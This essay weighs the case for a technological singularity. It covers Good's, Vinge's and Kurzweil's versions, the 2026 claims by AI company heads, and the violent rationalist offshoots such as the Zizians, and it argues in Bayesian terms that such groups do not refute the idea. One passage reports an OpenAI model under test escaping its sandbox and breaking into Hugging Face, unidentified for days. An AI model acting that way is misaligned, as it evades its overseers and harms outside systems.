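# Is a Technological Singularity Plausible? The Case for and against, Apart from the Communities That Discuss It

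## What is claimed, and who discusses it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology changes so fast that human life afterward bears little resemblance to life before. Most people who expect a singularity think artificial intelligence (AI) will cause it. AI systems would become good at AI research and help build better AI systems, and each improvement would make the next come sooner. The idea goes back to the 1950s. It has attracted mathematicians, novelists and company founders and, since the 1990s, a few online communities whose members have sometimes arranged their lives around it.

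The Zizians, a small and violent group, came out of one of those communities. In a forum thread about them, one commenter wrote that any account of the group was incomplete unless it dealt with the cult-like world of singularity believers behind it, and that the forum itself was a milder case of the same thing, out of touch with reality. A second commenter accepted the link but argued that the group's foolishness was no more an argument against a singularity than quack radium cures were an argument against radioactivity. Neither defined "singularity", which people use for at least four different things, some much easier to defend than others.

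### Four meanings of one word

The oldest worked-out version comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which most later writers date to 1965, gives the better-known statement. It argues that a machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity could design a machine better than itself, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the argument depends on a repetition Good left implicit, in which the first system builds a second, the second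 builds a third, and so on. Good didn't specify how much each round would add or how long it would take, and most of the serious disagreement since then has been about those two quantities.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction author, made the word "singularity" famous. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) thought it a fair name for the upheaval he expected. He noted that the mathematician John von Neumann had used the word earlier, in a remark that ever-accelerating progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, but he thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge the essential thing was the arrival of minds greater than human, whether in computers, in networks, in people wired closely to machines or through biology. He wrote that these minds would bring us to a point where "our models must be discarded",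 and that without them we would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". His singularity is therefore first of all a limit on prediction, which he explained by comparing us with animals. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, whereas humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running through possibilities in their heads. Minds as far beyond us as we are beyond animals, he argued, would make our forecasts worthless.

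Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, based his case on history instead. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that technology improves exponentially because each generation of tools helps to make the next. Each method eventually reaches its limits, as vacuum tubes did, and another replaces it. He plotted 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century and found that computing speed per dollar had doubled every three years before 1950 and was doubling every year by the time he wrote. He estimated that the overall pace of technical progress was doubling about every decade, which would give the twenty-first century some 20,000 years' worth of progress at the 2001 rate. The computing figures are measurements, but the claim about all of technology is much less certain because there is no agreed unit of progress.

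The last meaning belongs to mathematics, where a quantity has a singularity at the point where it shoots off to infinity. Take a simple model of AI progress in which A stands for capability, and the speed at which A grows depends on how high it already is:

dA/dt = kAʳ

If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year, A reaches about 2.7 after ten years. If r is 2 instead, A reaches 2 after five years, 10 after nine, and 100 after about nine years and eleven months, and it passes every finite number before the ten years are up. On a graph, the curve climbs towards a vertical line, the asymptote, and never crosses it. Ord calls any growth of this sort "singular growth".

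Kurzweil did not claim that the rate of progress would become infinite, although *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his work, explains the name "singularity" by treating that rate as a function that goes to infinity. He wrote in the 2001 essay that growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". Ord found that he went further in a later exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec. There he preferred an equation in which the speed of growth is proportional to A log(A), because it avoids the asymptote, and he said it was hard to see how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". Growth under that equation is doubly exponential but finite at every date.

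Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real quantity to reach infinity. They expect the model to fail some time before the asymptote, though it can fit well over an enormous range of capability first. A commentator at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton complains that talk of technology "running into a singularity" misreads the physicists, who take a singularity as a sign of a theory not yet known. The complaint is fair against anyone who takes the infinity literally, but it doesn't apply to Vinge, who uses the word for the point where our models fail, which is close to the physicists' meaning.

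The three claims differ in other ways too. Kurzweil's does not require an intelligence explosion. If the pace of progress really doubled every decade, then after thirty years it would be eight times as fast, and three calendar years would bring about 24 years of progress at the old rate. Progress could reach that speed along a smooth curve, with no special moment. Kurzweil also rejects Vinge's limit on prediction, since he thinks people can already say meaningful things about life after the singularity. Good's loop could stop after a few rounds, leaving better AI and a world much like ours. None of the three claims requires anything to grow to infinity, so a proof that this is impossible in a finite universe would not refute them.

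### Three claims, and what would count as each

AI companies have two main ways of making better systems. They can use more compute, the computing power that goes into training AI models, running them and carrying out experiments, or they can get more out of the compute they have. Algorithmic efficiency measures the second. For example, if a new training method reaches last year's performance with a third of last year's compute, efficiency has tripled. Efficiency is especially important here because, once AI systems can do research, a company that doubles their efficiency can run twice as many of them on the same chips.

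Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the feedback in which AI systems contribute to the research that produces better AI systems. Ord uses the term broadly, to cover cases where humans still do nearly all the work, cases where they do none, and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. RSI in this sense has begun, since AI systems have already found a faster way to multiply matrices (the basic operation in training a model) and now write much of the code for their successors. Others reserve the term for a machine that improves its successor with no human directing the work. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney stress that this is far off, because a model never edits its own weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) as it runs, and humans start every improvement loop it contributes to. Both descriptions are accurate, so the claim that RSI has started is not very informative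 without saying how much of the work the AI does and how much faster progress has become as a result.

These terms are so loose that it is easy to prove one claim and then present it as proof of another. I therefore split the question into three claims about the foreseeable future, meaning the next two to three decades. Most of the evidence bears on the next ten years.

1. *AI progress will stay fast or speed up.* This is true if AI systems go on gaining ability at least as quickly as they have in the mid-2020s, and false if the gains level off, whether for want of compute, money or ideas. Who or what does the research makes no difference.
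2. *AI progress will become an intelligence explosion*, in which AI's own contribution compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Two things would have to appear together: a jump in capability that used to take years, and good evidence that the AI systems' research caused it, as opposed to more chips or more staff. The clearest sign would be self-sustaining acceleration, progress that keeps speeding up even while the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. Growth to infinity is not required.
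3. *AI will bring singularity-grade change to the world*, packing decades of progress at the recent pace into a few years or less, across science and the economy and not only in AI. An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year takes about twenty years to grow by half. To do that in three years it would have to grow by about 14 per cent a year, and medicine, energy and manufacturing would have to show something comparable in their own terms.

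The claims support one another, but one can be true while another is false. Fast progress could continue for decades without an explosion. An explosion could produce far better software while clinical trials, building permits and power stations took as long as they do now. The world could also change as much as it would in a singularity without an explosion, if steady progress went on long enough and people put the results to use quickly.

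### The dispute of 2026

AI systems in late 2026 are capable enough to make this a practical question. The nonprofit evaluator METR tracks their time horizon, which is how long a task can be, measured by the time a skilled human needs for it, for a model to complete it half the time. Harsh Shivam's *AI singularity explained* reports that the time horizon rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to roughly twelve hours by early 2026, and it has kept rising since. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May. Shivam also notes that Anthropic's Fable 5 model helped to produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical problem that had been open for decades. The abilities are uneven, though. On ARC-AGI, a test of learning new skills from visual puzzles, people score close to 100 per cent,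 but the best model scored 30.2 per cent in July, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*.

That summer several heads of AI companies said that the singularity was near or had come. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said in May that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity." Elon Musk wrote on 22 July that we are in it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed in a podcast released three days later, saying "This is the moment" (TechCentral, 2026).

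They were making different claims. Musk pointed to AI systems that had exceeded their assumed limits by solving open mathematical problems and breaking into outside computer systems. Those are good reasons to think AI progress is fast, but they are not evidence that AI is driving its own improvement. Altman seems to have meant a long transition that has already started. A year earlier he had written of a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, which he distinguished in the same essay from a system rewriting its own code autonomously. *奥特曼马斯克豪言*, an article on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, reports that he called progress gradual, not explosive. On that description, Altman's singularity is nearly the opposite of Good's intelligence explosion. Hassabis, in speaking of foothills, was forecasting a singularity that has not yet arrived.

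Critics applied their own standards. Asked whether the singularity had arrived, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered "No, and nor does Altman", and cited Altman's own expectation that AI might do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Russell was judging whether an intelligence explosion had happened, and he and Altman may agree about that. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, went through several definitions and found that none had been met. He pointed out that humans have not merged with machines, and that current AI could do no more than two of the ten expert-level tasks he had chosen for a bet. He also noted that companies that boasted of replacing staff with AI were hiring again, which is evidence about the wider economy but only weak evidence about the pace of AI research.

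Marcus also argued that AI had not escaped human control, since people could still shut it off. He cited a July incident in which an OpenAI model under test got out of its sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A human had launched that test with reduced safeguards. But people can shut off a system only if they have noticed it, and TechCentral points out that OpenAI took days to identify the intruder as its own.

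Some of the disagreement remains even after the terms are defined. TechCentral put the question to two South African experts, the technology investor Steven Boykey Sidley and the computer scientist Benjamin Rosman. Both accepted the same test, which was whether AI is building better AI. Sidley thought Claude would do most of the work of building its next version, and that the singularity had therefore begun. Rosman would not say so with confidence, and warned that most of the relevant evidence is held inside the companies. The 80 per cent figure cannot settle their disagreement, because designing a new model involves choosing the architecture, the data and the experiments as well as writing code.

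The neuroscientist Anil Seth raised a different objection in Live Science. An exponential curve looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind from any point on it, so the feeling of being at a turning point is no evidence of one. He is right about exponentials. But when growth is faster than exponential, the doubling time keeps shrinking, unlike in exponential growth. Researchers can look for that in data, which is a better guide than the feeling.

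In November, Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reported another definition from Silicon Valley, a turning point at which AI drives change faster than humans can keep up. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote the same month that "Superintelligence is arriving" and warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself.

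### The communities

Long before company heads talked this way, much smaller groups were discussing the singularity. Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including ageing and perhaps death. In the 1990s many of them met on the email list of the Extropians, a transhumanist group that strongly favoured markets and optimism. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the singularity there with Vinge for two weeks, starting with whether humans could understand their successors at all. The participants included Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager.

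Singularitarianism is narrower than transhumanism. Its adherents believe that a singularity is coming and that people should work to bring it about or to make it go well. Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build a superhuman AI, but came to think that such an AI would probably be disastrous unless somebody first worked out how to make it safe. The institute turned to that safety problem and later changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

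The rationalist community formed around Yudkowsky's essays and LessWrong, the forum he started in 2009. Its stated subject is how to think more clearly, and AI has preoccupied its members from the start. They have never agreed about the singularity. The LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence explosion* entry refers to a long debate in which the economist Robin Hanson disputed Yudkowsky's picture of a single AI project quickly getting far ahead of all others. In a later paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky restated Good's argument as a question about the returns on reinvested intelligence, and called it an open problem.

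These circles have close and rather uncomfortable ties to the AI companies. DeepMind's founders met an important early investor, Peter Thiel, through the Singularity Institute's conference. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in human-level AI and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Several of Anthropic's founders and early backers had links to effective altruism, a movement for doing good by calculation that overlaps heavily with the rationalists. Yudkowsky, meanwhile, wants the companies to stop. Plenty of people in the industry have no connection with any of this. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said in March 2026 that AI had in effect already matched human intelligence, and has since dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*

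## How some groups built around the idea came to do harm

Most people in these communities have harmed no one, but a few small groups have done serious harm. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Ozy Brennan counted perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs that had grown out of the rationalist community. Some of them seem to have hurt nobody. The best known are Leverage Research and Black Lotus, both of which left former members traumatised, and the Zizians, whom investigators link to six violent deaths.

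### The Zizians

Outsiders call the circle around Jack LaSota, a blogger known as Ziz, the "Zizians". The journalist Max Read pieced together her history in January 2025, mostly from documents other rationalists had collected. LaSota trained as a computer engineer and moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2016, hoping to work on AI safety. She went to events at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on clearer thinking. Someone senior at CFAR told her she would probably do the cause more harm than good, and by 2019 she had turned against both organisations. According to Ian Leslie's *Rationalist Cults of Silicon Valley* (2025), CFAR co-founder Anna Salamon thought LaSota and her friends had come hoping to be "main characters", found that they weren't, and decided to be main characters anyway.

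On her blog, LaSota argued that any creature that might be sentient is a person with full human rights, and that eating meat is therefore part of a holocaust. She also claimed that each half of the brain is a separate person, who may or may not be good. She wrote that one human in 20 has a single good half and one in 400 has two. Members tried to train themselves to sleep with one half of the brain at a time. In November 2019, LaSota and three others put on masks and barricaded the entrance to a CFAR reunion, and police arrested them. She later skipped bail, and a lawyer told the court that she had apparently died in a boating accident. She was in fact alive, and police next encountered her at the scene of the first killing.

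In November 2022 several of the group were living on land in California that belonged to Curtis Lind, an 80-year-old who was trying to evict them over unpaid rent. According to Read, one of them stabbed him through the chest with a sword. Lind shot two of them, and one, Emma Borhanian, died. On New Year's Eve someone shot and killed Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of another member, Michelle Zajko, at their home in Pennsylvania. Lind recovered and became the main witness in the sword case, but an attacker stabbed him to death on 17 January 2025. Three days later Border Patrol agents in Vermont stopped a car carrying two members, Teresa Youngblut and Felix Bauckholt. An agent shot and killed Bauckholt in the shootout that followed, and David Maland, one of the agents, also died. Six people died in all, two of them members of the group.

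Courts have settled very little of this. The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* reported in February 2026 that no case had gone to trial. California had charged Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham over the attack on Lind, and had charged Maximilian Snyder with Lind's murder. Dao's lawyer said that his client was not guilty and that the court had paused the case to examine Dao's mental competency.

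Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murder, and prosecutors are seeking the death penalty, according to The Independent's *Members of Zizians group attend hearing ahead of Maryland trespassing trial*. The case had its first hearing in more than a year on 28 September 2026. The two sides were still sharing evidence, and the judge set another hearing for 23 November, as Keays (2026) reported in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*. Agents said they had pulled the car over because a database wrongly listed Bauckholt's visa as expired. But in a motion described in NEPM's *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (2026), the defence argues that the agents already knew the visa was valid and had decided, before anyone fired, to take the pair out of the car by force.

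In June 2026 a Pennsylvania prosecutor charged Michelle Zajko with first-degree murder and conspiracy over her parents' deaths. He conceded that there was no "smoking gun" and said she had not acted alone, according to WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder*. Law & Crime's *Mom trying to 'bury the hatchet' with daughter gunned down* adds that investigators do not know who fired. Zajko denies the killings. Nobody has charged LaSota with any of the six deaths, but she has pleaded not guilty to a federal charge of possessing guns and ammunition while a fugitive, which carries up to 15 years in prison (Moise 2026, *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare*). In November she won permission to represent herself in court (Fenton 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*).

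### Leverage Research and Black Lotus

Leverage Research was an independent research organisation whose goals included a complete theory of human psychology. Its first attempt, Connection Theory, was supposed to explain how a person's goals and beliefs fit together. Researchers drew charts of one another's minds. They also practised "belief reporting", in which someone resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. Brennan writes that a person in a passing bad mood might report not loving their partner, take this as a discovery about their real feelings, and end the relationship.

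When Connection Theory turned out to be incomplete, the researchers tried bodywork and other alternative practices. They came to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions and other unconscious signals. At first they called these processes "demons" as a metaphor, but many of them came to believe that the occult was a real way to manipulate the subconscious. In a 2021 essay quoted by Read, former member Zoe Curzi recalled group sessions of two to six hours spent identifying and removing a demon that a rival faction had planted. Eventually the factions fought one another with occult rituals, and the organisation broke apart. Former members told Brennan that no single person was to blame, and a trainer who broke someone down in a six-hour session might be losing sleep to panic attacks from her own sessions.

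Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, was led by Brent Dill. He built its shared outlook partly on a role-playing game, *Mage: The Ascension*, and taught that people are selfish and constantly deceive themselves and others. If an outsider was popular, Dill would point out or invent ways that person exploited the weak. In 2018 two people accused him of using drugs and emotional manipulation to push them into extreme sexual situations when they were 19 and he was about twice their age. CFAR, where he volunteered and worked, had looked into earlier complaints and largely cleared him. After an outcry it apologised, disbanded the committee responsible and banned him from its events. Dill did not respond to requests for comment from the reporters whose account Read quotes. One former member told Brennan that the cynicism had done more damage than the sexual violations or the pressure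 to take drugs, because it took so long to trust anybody again.

### How it happened

Brennan, a member of the rationalist community, interviewed ten people who had been associated with such groups, including all three of these. Most of them insisted that their group's beliefs were the main cause of what happened, whereas scholars of abusive groups often treat beliefs as excuses for control that really comes from threats, lost sleep or a manipulative leader. Leslie thinks outsiders tend to underestimate how sincerely such beliefs are held, and recalls that during the Waco siege the FBI could not quite believe that the Branch Davidians meant what they said about the end of the world.

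Brennan begins with the people the community attracted. Yudkowsky's essays, known as the Sequences, imply that somebody has worked out an art of thinking better, and that anyone who learns it can fix their own life and help shape the future of humanity. The promise is false, and it appeals most to people with serious problems. Many members of the troubled groups were mentally ill, traumatised or out of work, in a region with very high rents. A disproportionate number were transgender, and some of those had lost their families' support. Such people are easier to mistreat and find it harder to leave. Brennan does not accuse Yudkowsky of wanting such followers, and notes that he has kept his distance from community-building and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him.

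Newcomers also learned to distrust ordinary authority. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in both the Zizians and Leverage, told Brennan that rationalists often think mainstream ways of forming beliefs, including trusting experts, are very bad. Some then reason for themselves and do worse than the experts. Others notice that they can't do better alone and look for somebody who can. "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities," Taylor said. Deference doesn't usually end in violence. Many effective altruists defer to senior colleagues, and the worst result Brennan reports is some poorly thought-out opinions about charities. Deference becomes dangerous when the person deferred to is malicious or deluded and the follower has given up every independent way to find that out.

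Rationalists also admire two habits that are risky in combination. One is "taking ideas seriously", which means following a belief to all its consequences and acting on them. The other is "agency", a readiness to pursue goals by unusual means, even breaking rules. Brennan credits these habits with the community's early and correct warnings about Covid. But the normal way of doing things has known results because many people have tried it, whereas someone who acts on a new theory depends on the theory being right.

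Brennan's main example is the Zizians' decision theory, their view of how one ought to choose. Roughly, they reason that people have a motive to threaten you if they know you give in to threats, but not if they know you always fight back. They conclude that you should never give in, even when fighting will harm you far more than surrender would. This is a crude form of deterrence, and deterrence works only on people who know about the policy and are free to back off. A landlord seeking an eviction or an agent making a traffic stop would not know about the policy, so it would lead to a fight without deterring anyone.

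Brennan overstates how certain it is that this theory explains the killings. Brennan writes that the Zizians stabbed their landlord and got into a shootout "really actually because" they believed it, and reports that they had argued for it seriously and coherently long before they had any weapons. But Read found the doctrine of never surrendering on a website that rationalists had set up to warn people about the group, and could not find it in LaSota's own writing. Brennan also concedes that the Zizians have no former members to ask, so any account of their inner life is speculative. There are more ordinary possible motives too. Lind was evicting his tenants, and later he was a witness against them. Leslie reports that Snyder is alleged to have killed Lind to stop him testifying, a motive that doesn't depend on decision theory. On the other hand, Snyder seems to have had little contact with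 LaSota beyond reading her blog. If he did kill Lind, a leader's day-to-day control can't explain it, and the ideas become a more likely explanation.

High stakes made extreme demands look reasonable. Several interviewees named consequentialism, the view that only an act's results make it right or wrong, as one of the riskiest ideas to take seriously. Dill persuaded some of his followers that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed. If that were true, almost any amount of their time, money or sex would be worth giving to help him recover. The same reasoning applies to any sufficiently large benefit, and preventing human extinction is about as large a benefit as there is.

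The groups also spent enormous amounts of time talking about themselves. One person told Brennan that daily life had included tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip signalled an intention to let down one's comrades. Brennan argues that after five hours of this, any small conflict feels both profound and impossible to solve. Members also heard few outside views. Leverage's researchers lived together and mostly dated one another, and the organisation handled their meals, transport and even post. Its research groups kept their work secret from each other, so the saner ones could not check the rest. Dill managed dissent more deliberately. If a follower objected to something he had done, he would ask several others about it, then send the one who agreed with him to talk to the objector.

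Groups that worked on something outside themselves did much better. Benton House, the first rationalist group house, set out to recruit talented young rationalists and asked a lot of them. One member, Mike Blume, was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he entered the community, which helped him learn real skills and become less depressed. Someone from one of these healthier groups remembered learning to drive, getting a first programming job and playing games that train people to judge their own confidence. Within Leverage, a team that was incubating a cryptocurrency stayed fairly normal, while the teams that held ten-hour sessions on Connection Theory had a reputation for being cultish even among their colleagues. CFAR works on psychology too, but it mostly tried its techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour at a time and dropped the techniques that didn't seem to help. Programmers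 can see when their code fails, and volunteers can say that an exercise was useless, but a theory about a housemate's hidden motives never has to pass a test like that.

### How much of it was about AI

The beliefs that caused the harm were mostly about subjects other than the singularity. The Zizians' were about animals, the halves of the brain and how to respond to threats, Leverage's were about the mind, and Dill's were about human selfishness. None of these beliefs depends on how fast AI improves or whether it will ever improve itself.

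AI did matter to the people involved, though. LaSota came to the Bay Area because of it, and in their pamphlet, the 2019 protesters attacked MIRI's plan for making a future AI safe and asked why extinction and utopia should be the only two possible futures. Brennan says that expecting AI soon had two main effects. It made people feel that nothing else was worth doing, including jobs they could have got. Few of them had the skills for AI research or policy, so some attached themselves to any project that claimed to help, and others spent years trying to repair the personal failings they thought were keeping them from saving the world. The expectation also made them feel important. An interviewee familiar with the Zizians said that living in such a story makes small things seem very big and big things seem small, until a gunfight with the police is on the same level as an argument about who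 washed the dishes.

Other beliefs could have raised the stakes as much. Someone who thinks every slaughterhouse is a site of mass murder already sees an emergency, with or without AI. And at Benton House, Blume held the same belief about AI as the people for whom things ended badly. He told Brennan that he used to get out of bed because the whole future of the observable universe depended on his learning to program. He now works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health charities.

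### How far to trust this account

Brennan conducted only ten interviews across several groups, and chose the groups mainly because they had gone wrong. Nobody has counted the people who passed through the community, or studied a matching set of groups formed around, say, music or politics. Half a dozen bad groups would be alarming in a community of two thousand people but unremarkable in one of two hundred thousand. One of Brennan's interviewees suspects that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, only "more interestingly dysfunctional", since a murder with a philosophy behind it gets more attention than an ordinary one. A study of groups will also miss anyone who does harm alone out of fear of AI or faith in it.

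The contrast between inward-looking and outward-looking groups is the most useful finding, and the comparison inside Leverage is the best support for it, because those teams shared an employer and a culture. But nobody assigned people to teams at random. The steadier researchers may have preferred to work on the cryptocurrency, and a team that is already falling apart has more reason to talk about its feelings, so the long sessions could be partly a result of a team's problems.

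Brennan acknowledges being close to the subject. The interviewees included former partners and the father of a friend of Brennan's child. That closeness got people to talk who are often hostile to outsiders, but it may also have made the community look better than it is. Another risk is that people who pride themselves on acting on their beliefs will say that beliefs drove what they did, even where loneliness or a bullying friend mattered more. Insiders also disagree about who was responsible. In 2021 Taylor wrote that there had been psychotic breaks and pressure from superiors at MIRI and CFAR themselves. Scott Alexander, a prominent rationalist blogger, blamed a circle around a former head of MIRI, and Taylor disputed his account.

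Read is much harsher than Brennan, who sees a "remarkably functional" community with some bad offshoots. Read thinks the whole programme of self-improvement produces potential cult members. He cites LessWrong's own description of who will like the site, which includes people who want to improve themselves, will change their minds when they meet a compelling argument, and aren't afraid of weird conclusions. These qualities are each good on their own, but he argues that together they describe someone who feels inadequate, wants company and can be talked into anything. He places the movement in a Californian tradition that includes Scientology and the Manson Family. He also quotes reporting in which five women said that men in the community had sexually assaulted or mistreated them, and women who complained said they were ostracised while the men were protected.

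Read worked from documents for about a week, and his theory explains too much, since many people fit that description and never join a harmful group. But he is right that the trouble extended beyond the fringe. CFAR, one of the community's central institutions, failed in its first response to the complaints about Dill, and Brennan says little about this. Read also points out that the community discouraged the skill of dismissing an argument because it sounds nuts, without first refuting it point by point. Brennan similarly advises members to trust a chain of reasoning less the longer and more abstract it is, especially if it concludes that hurting someone is acceptable, and to keep some acts, such as murder, off limits however good the argument for them seems.

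## What a group's failings can and cannot show about the technology

Cultish behavior among people who expect a singularity does not by itself show that one isn't coming. Someone who has just read about the Zizians may well draw that conclusion, but it is a claim about computers, research and the economy over the next few decades. To get there from the behavior of some people in California, the argument needs another premise. It might be that cultish groups believe so many false things that their believing something counts against it, or that nobody would take the idea seriously if these groups hadn't promoted it.

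The second suggestion is historically wrong. Good described an intelligence explosion decades before LessWrong existed, so the rationalist community's failings can't explain his views. But the community did spread the idea, and its reliability as a source matters a good deal to the many people who first heard of it there.

### Where a belief came from

Judging a belief by its origin instead of its merits is known as the genetic fallacy ("genetic" as in "genesis"). The philosopher Kevin Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the usual explanation of the error, which is that a belief's truth depends on its content. If the cat is on the mat, the belief that it is there is true whether a priest or a convict holds it, and whether it came from eyesight or a blow to the head. Likewise, a politician may take a position on gun control only because a study showed that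 her constituents would otherwise vote her out, but the position may still be right.

Klement thinks the textbooks go too far when they treat it as always a mistake to judge a belief by how it arose. If I believe the cat is on the mat because I see it there in good light, how I came to believe it is an excellent reason to think it true. Yudkowsky makes the same point in *The Genetic Fallacy* with the chess computer Deep Blue. People who can't evaluate a move themselves still trust the computer's moves because they understand how its program searches through the possibilities.

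It is harder to argue from a belief's origin that the belief is false. Klement says the process that produced it must yield false beliefs much more often than true ones, as a teenager might who is determined to disagree with his parents about everything. Wishful thinking is not usually that bad, and neither is a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random and is right about half the time. Learning that a friend got a belief from an eight-ball removes a reason to share the belief but doesn't give a reason to think it false.

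The philosopher of science Maarten Boudry finds this too lenient. In *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021), he writes that Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and that the tobacco industry later used this against smoking bans elsewhere. The industry's argument was bad because we have overwhelming independent evidence that smoking is harmful. But Boudry thinks a belief's origin is irrelevant only when we have evidence that strong, and for most beliefs we don't. At a Ouija board, people rest their hands on a cup that spells out messages, supposedly from the dead. Psychologists have found that the participants push the cup themselves with tiny movements they don't notice. That doesn't strictly disprove ghosts, but hardly anyone who understands it would still take the messages seriously. Similarly, if a friend says the CIA is tapping his phone,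 and you learn that he suffers from persecutory delusions, you stop believing him.

I think the two philosophers disagree less than it seems. The CIA taps very few people's phones, so the friend's claim was improbable before he made it and is improbable again once you disregard his word. The question put to the eight-ball had even odds to begin with. In both cases, the discovery removes support the belief seemed to have, and how much support remains depends on everything else you know.

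There is better evidence for a singularity than for ghosts, because AI systems exist and outsiders can measure how quickly they improve. But the evidence that this improvement will feed on itself is not as good as the evidence that smoking is harmful. So the believers' behaviour might deserve some weight in judging the claim, and it is possible to estimate roughly how much.

### Working out the probabilities

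Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, is easiest to use with odds:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. It is above one when the evidence supports the claim, below one when the evidence counts against it, and exactly one when the evidence is irrelevant.

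Suppose you put the probability of singularity-grade change in the next few decades at 30 per cent, or odds of 3 to 7, and then learn that a violent group has formed among the people who expect it. If such a group was equally likely to form whether or not the change is coming, your estimate stays at 30 per cent, however dreadful the group's crimes were. If the probability of such a group forming was 0.5 if the change is coming and 0.6 if it isn't, you multiply the odds by about 0.83, and your estimate falls to about 26 per cent. For your estimate to fall to 5 per cent, the group would have to be about eight times as likely to form if the change isn't coming.

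Yudkowsky applied this reasoning to flying saucers in a passage Econlib (2011) quoted. Many embarrassing people believe in flying saucers, he wrote, but that can't be evidence against aliens unless aliens would suppress the saucer cults. His condition is too narrow, because anything that makes cults rarer when a claim is true would also make them evidence against it. For example, a false claim has little good evidence to persuade ordinary people, so a larger share of its believers may be people who mainly want to belong to something. That seems to me the best reason for putting the ratio below one.

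A violent group could also be evidence for the claim. If a real upheaval is coming, its early signs may frighten more people, and frightened people may form more extreme groups. If the probability of such a group is 0.6 when the claim is true and 0.5 when it is false, the group's existence would raise an estimate of 30 per cent to 34 per cent. Nobody has measured this effect or the opposite one, and I doubt that either is large. A technology that arrives in 2040 could have influenced a group in 2019 only through signs visible at the time, which were faint.

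In *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* (2007), written years before the Zizians existed, Yudkowsky also argued that any group with an unusual goal, whether good, bad or silly, drifts towards cultishness unless its members keep working against it. His main example was a news site's allegation that Wikipedia's top administrators were using a secret mailing list to hunt for critics, and that one of them had banned a productive contributor after deciding that anyone so productive must be a spy. Even if the allegations were true, they would not show that volunteers can't write an encyclopedia.

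Yudkowsky is hardly neutral here, since he had a cause of his own to defend, and the essay gives examples but no count. Even if he is right that every cause drifts this way, causes built on false claims could drift faster. Still, the example makes a ratio near one to eight hard to believe.

### When the believers are your source

The believers' conduct matters much more if you believe in the singularity because they told you about it. One reader replied to the Econlib post that having many alien cultists is a reason to doubt reports of alien sightings, since the witnesses are probably cultists. That is correct, and it is compatible with what Yudkowsky wrote, because the cultists make the reports weaker evidence without making aliens less likely.

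Suppose a woman gives the singularity a 20 per cent chance, then moves to 50 per cent because a group she trusts tells her it is coming. Her odds have risen from 1:4 to 1:1, so she has treated the group's statement as four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Later she learns that the members would have said the same whatever the evidence. Their statement is then equally likely either way, and she should return to 20 per cent. Annoyance with the group is no reason to go lower. If she decides instead that the members respond to evidence a little, and that their statement is 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, she should settle at about 27 per cent.

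The LessWrong post *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information* states as a general rule that supporters' bad reasons for believing a claim can cancel evidence that would have made it more probable, but can't make it less probable than it was to begin with. In the post's example, two respected archaeologists are both Mormon. One announces evidence that Native Americans descend from ancient Israelites, and the other that Zulus descend from Australian Aboriginal people. The claims sound equally odd, but Mormons have a religious reason to believe the first, so the second archaeologist is more likely to have found real evidence.

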